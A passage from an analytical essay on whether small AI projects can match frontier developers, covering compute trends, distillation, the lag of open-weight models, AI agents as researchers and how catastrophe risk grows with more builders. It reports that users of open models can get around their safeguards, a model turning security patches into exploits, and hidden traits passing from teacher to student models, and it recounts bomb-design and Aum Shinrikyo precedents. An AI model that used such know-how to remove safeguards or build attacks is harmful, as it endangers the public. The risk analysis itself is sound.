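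All these times refer to a fixed target, and the frontier will not stay at Grok 4. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, then even at the fastest rate, by the time the small project matches Grok 4 the leaders will be using about 75 times as much computing as Grok 4 did. They will have the better methods too. (Nobody can keep up fivefold growth for ten years, since that would be almost 10 million times as much computing.)

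Grok 4 isn't human-level AI. If human-level AI takes 100 times as much computing as Grok 4 with the same methods, the small project has to wait another 4.2 years at a threefold yearly gain, 2.6 years at sixfold, or 1.1 years at 60-fold. A better design might reduce the computing needed, and it's possible that no amount would be enough without one.

### Improvements that mostly help large models

The years in the table are based on the assumption that an improvement helps a small training run as much as a large one. But the *Origin* paper traced much of the historical gain to changes that help large runs more than small ones.

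For models trained with around 10^18 FLOP, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* calculates from the paper's results a gain of about 155 times between 2012 and 2023, compared with 22,000 times at the frontier. This is 1.58 times a year instead of 2.5. Someone who used the frontier's history to predict what a hobbyist could train in 2023 would have overestimated the gain by a factor of about 140.

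The example project, with 8 × 10^21 FLOP, would fall somewhere between these two cases. Most of the changes the researchers tested, however, helped equally at all sizes. In the speed contest, contributors have made only slightly bigger gains on the 124-million-parameter model than on one nearly three times larger.

Some tricks only work at one model size, however. Jordan has warned that certain contest improvements probably won't transfer to larger models, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* also predicts that not every gain will generalise. A small project that spends a year perfecting a method on tiny models may therefore lose some of its gains when it rents more chips to train larger ones.

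### Whether small models catch up anyway

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a cheap model doesn't need as much computing as the leaders to be nearly as good. They start with a formula for how a language model's loss depends on its training compute, *C*:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*^(−0.155)

The 1.7 would remain even with a perfect model, because human writing is never completely predictable. Each doubling of the computing, *C*, cuts the second term by about 10%, so the reductions get smaller and soon there is little left to remove.

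For the small project's 8 × 10^21 FLOP, the formula gives a loss of about 2.13. For 5 × 10^26 it gives 1.78. So 60,000 times as much computing reduces the model's uncertainty from about 8.4 equally likely tokens to about 5.9. (This is only an illustration, since the formula describes models from around 2022 and a large part of Grok 4's training wasn't next-word prediction.)

The paper assumes that better methods and cheaper chips make everyone's money go about 3.9 times further each year, and that the leaders increase their spending about 3.6-fold a year. In this example, five years of those trends would widen the gap in computing from 60,000-fold to about 35 million-fold. But the gap in loss would fall from 0.35 to 0.14, because the leaders would be spending more and more to remove the last bit of avoidable error. In the model, a leader's advantage over a group with a fixed budget grows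 until a few years after that budget was the best anyone had, then shrinks.

This helps small projects less than it seems to, because people care about a model's abilities rather than its loss. A model with slightly lower loss may rarely make mistakes in a proof where another often does, and small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If one model gets 99% of steps right and another gets 95%, their chances of completing 50 steps without an error are about 61% and 8%. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson include a version of this effect and find that the leaders keep their advantage longer on tasks with more steps.

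They also admit that the argument covers only models that learn to predict a fixed body of text. Developers now also train models with rewards for solving problems, and on material that other models have written. That kind of training may have no equivalent of the 1.7, so the leaders could keep learning new things. This is a serious limitation, because much recent progress has come from those methods.

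Their real-world evidence is mixed. When they compared the best models at a fixed low price with the best models overall, the gap in scores on a harder version of MMLU shrank quickly. But those cheap models came from companies with plenty of computing power, so the result is more useful for running a model than for building one. When they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing.

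The paper's 3.9-fold annual improvement also relies on Ho and colleagues' figure of a 2.8-fold gain in methods. If a small project's methods improve only 1.6-fold a year while the leaders' improve 2.8-fold, the gap in loss still shrinks, but to 0.22 after five years instead of 0.14. The *Origin* paper makes this one look somewhat too hopeful, and Hans Gundlach led both.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes how falling costs also help large developers. When a method becomes twice as efficient, more people can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), but everyone who already had computing power can also train a better model than before (the performance effect). A company that can afford 10^26 FLOP uses the new method at full scale instead of keeping the savings, and reaches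 abilities that nobody had before.

Muon's history fits this well. People in a public contest developed it on eight chips, and companies with thousands of chips then used it to train much stronger models. Improvements that work best at large scale make the performance effect even stronger.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both imply that a fixed level of ability gets cheaper until small projects can afford it. They differ over whether large developers will still have a useful advantage by then, which depends mostly on whether there is a ceiling beyond which more ability stops being useful. There clearly is one for recognising handwritten digits, where a cheap model is already about as good as anyone needs. There may not be one for scientific research, or for a contest between two AI systems in which being slightly better is enough to win. Whether a small project could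 ever train human-level AI depends less on the ceiling than on the price of reaching that level. If these arguments are right, a small project would most likely get there several years after a large developer.

The exception would be a small team that made a big improvement and kept it secret, because the performance effect only helps large developers who know about the method. Even a secret method 1,000 times more efficient than everyone else's would leave the eight-chip project 60 times short of Grok 4, although a project that used it on three dozen chips for a year would almost match Grok 4. The speed contest has produced nothing like that. Its 77 published records together gave an improvement by a factor of 31, and most of that came from other people's research.

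## Starting from published models and using AI systems as staff

A small project can skip most of that computing by downloading a model someone else has trained. The Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The eight H100s in the previous section's example would take about 60 years to do that much computation, while downloading the finished model takes an hour or two on a fast home connection.

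The project then has to make the model better at something. The two usual ways are fine-tuning and distillation.

### What goes into fine-tuning

Fine-tuning needs a trained model and a set of examples, usually requests paired with good answers. Training works much as it does in pre-training, with the answers as the text to predict. The resulting model is the same size, with slightly different parameters, and costs the same to run. It keeps most of the information in the original, including the mistakes.

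The main obstacle for an amateur is memory. During training, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes, because the software also stores the latest adjustment and running averages of earlier ones. A model with 32 billion parameters therefore needs about 512 gigabytes, the combined memory of sixteen RTX 5090 gaming cards.

In 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published a cheaper fine-tuning method called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one layer contains a grid of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all. LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, which together have only 131,072 numbers to train, 128 times fewer. In 2023 Tim Dettmers and colleagues combined LoRA with 4-bit storage of the original parameters and fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte chip in a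 day.

### What a student model inherits

In distillation, the examples come from a stronger model, called the teacher. In the original form of the method, the student model learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The student's loss for each token is:

loss = −Σ *p*(token) × log *q*(token)

Here *p* is the teacher's probability, *q* is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6% as the capital of Australia, the student learns both the right answer and the most plausible wrong one. But companies that sell access to a model usually provide only its text output, so a small project generally has to fine-tune on the teacher's written answers.

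A model trained on a stronger model's answers can easily pick up its style without its ability. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training examples didn't cover.

A student model can also inherit traits from its teacher that don't appear in the training examples. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. This worked only when teacher and student started from the same or a very similar model, but a small project that inspects its training examples could still miss a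 problem that came from the teacher.

### The cheap reasoning models of 2025

In late 2024 the best new models were reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known one. In early 2025 several university groups trained ordinary open-weight models to reason in a similar way for less than the price of a laptop.

The Sky-T1 team at Berkeley used Alibaba's open reasoning model QwQ to write solutions to problems in mathematics, science and programming. They threw out solutions with wrong answers and fine-tuned another Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the remaining 17,000. The fine-tuning took 19 hours on eight H100s.

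Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used far less data for their model, s1. They collected 59,000 questions and picked 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. Google's Gemini wrote the reasoning for each one. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The group also made s1 think for longer by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop, and the model often went on to find its own mistake.

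Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley trained small Qwen models without a teacher model. In their project, TinyZero, the models played an arithmetic game, combining a few numbers to reach a target, and got a reward for correct solutions. With enough practice, a 3-billion-parameter model began to try different combinations and check its work. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, only learned to guess.

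The table gives scores on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

| Project | Training material | Chip cost | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 solutions from QwQ | about $450 | 16.7% | 43.3% |
| s1 | 1,000 solutions from Gemini | about $20 | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| TinyZero | rewards in an arithmetic game | under $30 | none | none |

The exam has only 30 questions. Sky-T1 and s1 started from the same model, but one group measured that model at five correct answers and the other at eight, so small differences between the projects mean very little. The gains of eight and nine questions are too large to be luck, and scores on other tests also improved. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions where guessing gets 25%, Epoch AI lists 47% for the starting model and 59.6% for s1.

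These costs are for the final training run only. They exclude salaries, failed attempts and, above all, the cost of making Qwen and the teacher models.

### How much of the skill was already there

Qwen2.5 was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, so the 32-billion-parameter version took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, s1's fine-tuning took about 10^19 FLOP, or 1/350,000 as much. That little training is very unlikely to have taught the model mathematics. More likely, it taught the model to reason at greater length with mathematics it had already learned.

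One way to check is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. If it has a 2% chance of solving a problem, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99%. Training that raises the 2% to 50% makes the model far more useful, but the original model could already solve the problem. Yang Yue and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2025 on models trained with rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models usually solved more problems.

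That same year, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so they must have brought out something the model had already learned in Alibaba's training. Random rewards mostly failed to improve models from other developers.

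Distillation can add more than training with rewards does. Yue and colleagues found that distilled models solved problems the original models couldn't solve even with many attempts. DeepSeek tried both methods on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 47% on the AIME after training with rewards alone, and 72.6% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's much larger R1. So a small project can give its model new skills through distillation, but those skills come from a model that a large developer built.

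The small projects didn't stay ahead for long, either. In April 2025, three months after s1, Alibaba released Qwen3-32B, which has reasoning built in and scored 66.8% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch's data. By July, a model of similar size from the Korean company LG had reached 74%. Anyone who spent that spring improving s1 could have gotten a better model by waiting to download a newer one.

Large developers have since taken this later stage of training much further. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the Chinese company Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning the training done after pre-training. This counts against the view that only pre-training matters. But Z.ai achieved these gains by scaling up post-training, which is very different from training for 26 minutes on 16 chips.

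Companies may be borrowing from each other as well. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi treats it as fact that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from Anthropic's Claude, though this is unproven. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* accepts that distillation helps open models keep up on benchmarks, but doubts that it helps much.

### How far open models are behind

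A small project's starting point depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. Its researchers calculated the lag for each day by taking the best open model and finding the last date when the leading model was not clearly better on an index that combines many tests.

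The four-month estimate counts an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in just 5% of the resampled estimates. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year on the index, so the average gap of 8 points equals nearly seven months of progress. Six months therefore looks like a better summary than four. Even that may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't release everything they have.

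The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' computer security skills that July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. The simulations had no defenders, and AISI regards these longer exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

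Other measurements mostly fall in the same range:

- NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, put that model about eight months behind in May.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives that lag for GLM-5.3 in October.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind.

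A lag of half a year is short compared with the time a small project would need to train a similar model, and it gives other people little time to prepare. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A developer can monitor and ban users of a closed model, but NIST (2026) notes that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards.

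### What runs on one gaming card

The best open models are still expensive to run. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, which take up about 540 gigabytes at 4 bits each plus some overhead, so the model needs something like a server with eight H100s. At $3 per chip-hour, that costs about $210,000 a year. A small project with a few dozen chips could run it, but a hobbyist with one gaming card could not.

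In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models a hobbyist could run on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 5090, matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months before. The card has just under 30 gibibytes of usable memory (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). About 6.6 go to the model's working memory for the conversation and 2 to other software, which leaves room for roughly 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Models of that size lagged the frontier by about seven months on two sets of exam questions and by just over twelve on a ranking based on users' preferences. Epoch thinks the practical lag may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests.

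The estimate assumes conversations of about 8,000 tokens. A reasoning model can easily write 20,000, and Epoch says the working memory would then take 15 gibibytes. That leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters, which seriously restricts anyone who wants a model to work on a long project.

Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicts that in roughly 18 months one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. Since GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, his prediction implies a total lag of about two years, at least twice Epoch's figure. He may be cautious, or the skills that matter now may be harder to fit into a small model than answering exam questions was.

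Smaller models have improved quickly. For *Small models, big threats*, Prateek Puri of the research organisation RAND collected results for over 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard. The model size needed to average 35% on six tests fell about tenfold in a year. The best score on the leaderboard was 52%, so that drop applies to middling ability. The leaderboard closed in early 2025, so the figures are older than the paper's 2026 date suggests.

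To simulate the campaigns mentioned earlier, Puri took real cases of fraud and disinformation, broke each into text, sound and images, and measured the work of generating them with models below 30 billion parameters. Ten V100 chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for the most demanding version of any campaign he studied.

He admits that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough to make the campaigns work, but the comparison with legitimate work doesn't depend on that. He also measured ordinary uses, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing phone calls, and every one needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit on computing power low enough to stop the fraud would therefore block all of these ordinary uses too.

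### AI agents as the research team

Small projects are also short of people, and AI agents might help. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a code editor, and carry out a long series of steps without instructions for each one.

AI agents cost little to run. AISI paid roughly $85 for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6, and estimated that a run of that length would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' prices. In its estimate for the speed contest, METR valued a skilled contributor's time at $150 an hour. At that rate, the GLM-5.2 run costs about as much as 18 minutes of the contributor's work.

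In March 2026, Karpathy published a simple example called autoresearch. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, and checks how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. The agent keeps the change if the result is better and undoes it if not, then tries another. It can run about 100 experiments overnight for around $25 of chip time.

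Karpathy let an agent work on *nanochat* in this way for about two days. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, and these also worked on a larger model. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, and a second round cut it to 1.65. Some of the changes corrected oversights in code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. He said the work wasn't groundbreaking research yet.

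The easy gains come first, so a small project shouldn't expect every round to match the first one's 12% speedup. If every round did, 60 rounds would make its methods about a thousand times more efficient, which is what it needs to reach the frontier. At two days each, that would take four months. But Prime Intellect's agents, working on code that dozens of people had already optimised, saved only 2% of the training steps in two weeks.

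Karpathy's loop also works because the agent can check a single number to see whether a change helped. Much of research is deciding which question to ask, which result to believe and what to try when everything fails, and those decisions have no score. Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one of the two with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

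Two cases are a small sample, and authors may be hard on work that departs from their own. But they are also most likely to notice its flaws. A hobbyist who can't do the research alone may be unable to tell good results from bad ones, and would then use scarce chip time following up the bad ones.

Newer models haven't clearly solved this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 trial of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. An assistant that falls short of that standard can still be very useful to someone who checks its work, so the trial casts more doubt on a project staffed entirely by AI than on one skilled person with many agents.

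Open models may be weaker staff than their test scores imply. Interconnects argued in spring 2026 that even the best of them couldn't work as agents as reliably as closed models across varied situations. By August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) considered GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the same programming and agent tasks as the closed models businesses pay for. Both could have been right at the time, given how much Z.ai and Moonshot released in between.

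Even excellent agents wouldn't remove the shortage of chips, because they need chips to run and more chips for their experiments. A company with 10,000 times as much hardware can run about 10,000 times as many copies of the same agent, and it can use its best models months before anyone outside. AI staff could therefore make a small project far more productive while leaving it just as far behind such companies.

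### Who decides what a small project can start from

Fine-tuning, distillation and using AI systems as staff all depend on models made by large developers. What a small project can achieve therefore depends more on what those developers publish or sell than on the project's own cleverness.

Companies that publish their models can stop doing so. Meta built its reputation among hobbyists on the open Llama models, but Epoch lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through the company's service. Alibaba, which made the starting model for both Sky-T1 and s1, also kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed. Companies that sell access to their models usually forbid customers to train competing models on the answers, and they can close the accounts of people who try.

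If every developer stopped publishing, small projects could keep using and improving the models they had already downloaded. But they would fall about a month further behind the frontier every month unless they found much better methods of their own. Whether developers should publish depends partly on whom to trust with the results.

The opposite case is more worrying for an authority that watches only large training runs. Suppose a company builds a model just short of human-level AI, and half a year later a competitor publishes an equally good one. A small project would then need only the missing part. A few people with rented chips might find it if it is a better way of using the model, but if it takes another enormous training run, they will have to wait for the next release.

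## Why the number of capable builders matters

A company that publishes a nearly human-level model could raise the number of groups able to build a human-level one from a handful to thousands. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of capable groups once people know the design he has in mind. The danger grows even if every new group is as careful as the existing ones, because one group's failure is enough to cause a disaster.

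Suppose there are *n* builders, and each has a chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, whatever the others do. One builder gets through the year safely with a chance of 1 − *p*. For all of them to get through, multiply that number by itself *n* times. So:

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p*, each builder's chance of causing a disaster in a given year, is 0.1%, the chance that at least one builder causes a disaster that year is about 0.5% with five builders and about 63% with a thousand. Over ten years, the chance is about 5% with five builders, and a disaster is almost certain with a thousand. Each of the thousand would have to be 200 times safer to bring their combined risk down to 0.5% a year.

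Nobody knows *p* for human-level AI, so 0.1% is only an illustration. But a safety record that is tolerable in an industry of five companies could be unacceptable in one of a thousand.

### When builders fail together

The formula assumes that builders fail independently, but real builders copy each other. Sky-T1 and s1 started from the same Alibaba model, and nearly everyone uses the transformer. A hidden flaw in something everyone uses could make them all fail at once.

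The table shows how much this matters for a thousand builders whose chance of failure averages 0.1% a year.

| How the failures are connected | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| No connection | 63% |
| Even odds that the common method is harmless or gives everyone a 0.2% chance | 43% |
| One shared component that fails everywhere or nowhere | 0.1% |

In all three cases the builders cause one disaster a year on average, but in the last case a thousand disasters happen in the same year, about once in a thousand years. It's much safer for everyone to share one component if society could not recover from even one disaster, but sharing looks a lot worse if society could recover from one and not from a thousand together.

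The middle case is probably the most realistic, because it also covers the situation where nobody knows whether a method is dangerous. That uncertainty applies to all the method's users at once.

Builders also differ in ability, so their number means little without some idea of what the additional ones can do. Suppose the five best builders each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and another 995 join them. If the newcomers are too weak to build anything very dangerous and have a 0.01% chance each, the total risk is about 10% a year. If they are capable but careless and have a 1% chance each, disaster is practically certain.

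Finally, builders react to each other. A near-disaster at one laboratory may frighten the others into taking more care, or they may skip tests to keep up with a rival. So *p* may rise or fall as *n* grows.

### The most optimistic builder decides

Well-meaning people can create a high risk when each acts on their own judgment. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider an action that affects everybody and that any member of a group can take alone. Each member estimates the action's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the action is in fact harmful, a larger group is more likely to include somebody whose error is large enough to make it seem beneficial. The paper's name for this is the unilateralist's curse.

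For example, suppose five developers each have a model they could publish. Publishing would be worth −1 on some scale of benefit to the world, and the developers' estimates of that value are typically off by about 1. Their estimates are −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.3. The average, −0.94, is very close to the true value, and four of the five correctly decide against publishing. The fifth publishes its model, which can't be withdrawn afterward.

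This group isn't unusually unlucky. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each developer has a 16% chance of estimating a true value of −1 as positive. The earlier formula then gives a 58% chance that at least one of five developers publishes, and a 97% chance with twenty.

Developers can reduce the problem without talking to each other if each asks what publishing is probably worth, assuming all the others considered it and decided against it. In one version of the model, where harmful and beneficial actions are equally common, four developers do best if each acts only when it estimates the action's value to be above 1. But each developer needs to know roughly how many others face the same choice, including secret projects, which nobody can count.

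Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should be more reluctant to act alone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, history doesn't clearly support the principle. That's a fair objection to a general rule, since people who ignored the consensus have also made discoveries and exposed wrongdoing. The objection is weaker for actions that nobody can undo, where one bad mistake may outweigh many successes.

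The curse also applies when any one party can block an action. If a treaty needs every country's signature, the country most pessimistic about the treaty decides whether it takes effect. An agreement to hold back human-level AI could therefore fail because one government misjudged it, even if nearly all the others judged it correctly.

### Easy nukes

Some people would cause a disaster on purpose. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could hardly keep this secret, because he would have to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing. A ban on nuclear physics would make students wonder what was so dangerous, and some would work it out. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but probably not before people had destroyed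 many cities.

In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom thinks this was luck. His vulnerable-world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as at least 15% of the world's people dying, or world GDP falling by more than half for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

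Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted that small groups are becoming more destructive, and said he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything similar. He also warned that extreme cases tend to make bad policy. A lack of past examples is decent evidence about gradual trends, but weaker evidence about a sudden discovery like the one in Bostrom's story.

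The number of people who can use a technology matters less if each use does limited damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could release a disease capable of killing billions, only one such team would need to succeed for billions to die.

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safer: restrict technology, change people's motives, get much better at preventing crimes, or establish effective global government. He thinks that stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but that delaying especially dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones could help.

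Some people would destroy civilization if they could, a group Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". He estimates that changing enough motives to halve this group might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a disaster would take one such person or many thousands. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each of five tenfold ranges, halving the group covers only about 0.3 of one range on a logarithmic scale, or 6% of the total.

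That leaves policing and global government. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what enough policing might involve. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officials intervene if somebody seems to be preparing an attack. It would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world GDP.

This system could itself cause a catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh these dangers. The risk also accumulates over time. If a surveillance system has a 1% chance each year of falling into a tyrant's hands, the chance over a century is 63%.

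Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that oppression may create more people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade after the Cultural Revolution ruins her life. The idea is plausible, though a novel isn't evidence of how often this happens. If he is right, surveillance would partly defeat its own purpose.

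### The same argument applied to AI

In *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020), Asya Bergal of the research group AI Impacts applied Bostrom's idea to AI. She considered scenarios in which a very large number of people can build dangerous AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. She thought this particularly likely if safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI and if progress depends more on software than on computing power.

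Human-level AI that was easy to build could cause a disaster by accident, whereas someone would have to set off an easy nuke deliberately. Suppose 20,000 groups of five people could build human-level AI. If one person in a million wants to destroy civilisation, those 100,000 people probably include none, unless such people are especially keen to join. But thousands of the groups might misunderstand what they had built, which is the kind of accident Yudkowsky feared in 2003.

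Existing methods don't meet Bergal's condition about software, because they need far more computing power than a small project has. Her scenario would require something like Byrnes's undiscovered design, or a large developer that publishes a system close to human level.

### A design and a working weapon

Two precedents suggest that knowing how to build something dangerous can be very different from being able to build it.

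In 1964 the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design an atomic bomb using only public sources. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn eventually left. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the team in this Nth Country Experiment finished a design for a plutonium bomb after about three person-years of work. A Livermore weapons designer told them it would have exploded with a force "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

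Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that this shows bombs are easy to design. Government censors removed most of the laboratory's evaluation. According to the surviving fragments, Livermore's own calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. The remark about Hiroshima is one man's recollection from decades later. The experiment is decent evidence that three good physicists can make a lot of progress on a bomb design using published work, but nobody built the bomb to test the design.

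Building the bomb would have been a much larger project. One appendix to the report estimated that making 50 kilograms of plutonium would take a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, costing about $60 million in 1960s money. Running them would take several hundred people and another $10 million a year. The team would also need skills that are hard to learn from documents, such as shaping an explosion precisely enough to compress the plutonium.

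According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tens of thousands of followers, access to hundreds of millions of dollars and scientists it had recruited. It made the nerve gas sarin and released it in the crowded Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people. The attack did a tiny fraction of the harm the cult hoped to do.

The cult's biological weapons did even worse. Rosenau's *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) examined why they failed despite the cult's money and dedicated staff. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who studied the cult, blamed a lack of practical skill. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that a trained person making chemical weapons can "follow the recipe", whereas growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel. But Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons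 efforts*, concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. A group that keeps trying may eventually succeed before the police catch it.

Building AI from scratch takes code and computing power, which correspond to a bomb's design and its plutonium. The precedents are fairly reassuring about that route, since publishing a method doesn't give anyone the computing power to use it. They are much less reassuring about open-weight models. Someone who downloads one gets the result of the expensive training stage, which is like receiving the plutonium along with the design. Practical skill is also easier to acquire in software, because a beginner can run many cheap experiments and copy the code of people who know more.

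Aum Shinrikyo's incompetence protected people because the cult had to succeed at something difficult before it could hurt anyone. A careless AI builder may instead be dangerous by making a capable system but failing to make it safe.

### Whether larger projects could defend everyone else

The best reason for optimism is that small projects would probably build human-level AI later than large developers. In that case, by the time a thousand small groups can build it, companies and governments should have much stronger systems, which they could use to fix security holes, detect attacks and develop vaccines. A system that would have been devastating without such defences might then do only minor damage.

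In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a cheap, simple method that lets a small group do catastrophic damage. Whether a method qualifies depends partly on what already exists. For example, a disease that would devastate one population may do little to another that is already immune. The order of development therefore matters, because strong defences built early could turn a recipe for ruin into an ordinary crime.

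In the formula, better defences reduce *p* while cheaper AI increases *n*. If the number of builders grows from five to a thousand, defences must make each builder about 200 times less likely to cause a disaster to keep the overall risk from rising. That may be achievable for known kinds of computer attack, where one fix can protect millions of machines, but it is harder to imagine for every kind of harm at once.

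Nielsen also describes "dominant" recipes for ruin, which are extremely difficult to defend against, no matter what other technology people have. One example would be a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, which he considers implausible. He takes more seriously the possibility of easily made machines that copy themselves out of control. A stronger AI on the defender's side may not help against a dominant recipe, and the only protection is to stop people from discovering or using it.

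Defence can also fail because it is slow. In the GLM-5.3 browser test, the defenders had already published the fixes and were still too late. If a thousand builders each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of disaster is 39% during a six-month delay in getting protection to everyone, and 8% during a one-month delay. If open models stay about half a year behind the frontier, large developers have roughly that long to build defences and persuade everyone else to install them. Hospitals and water companies often take longer than that to update their computers.

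The large developers must also be willing and able to protect other people. A company might keep its best system for its own use, or the system might be unsafe. If a small team found a new design and reached a hard takeoff before anyone else had a comparable system, the defenders would have no stronger AI to use.

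## What authorities can see, and where small projects fall outside the rules

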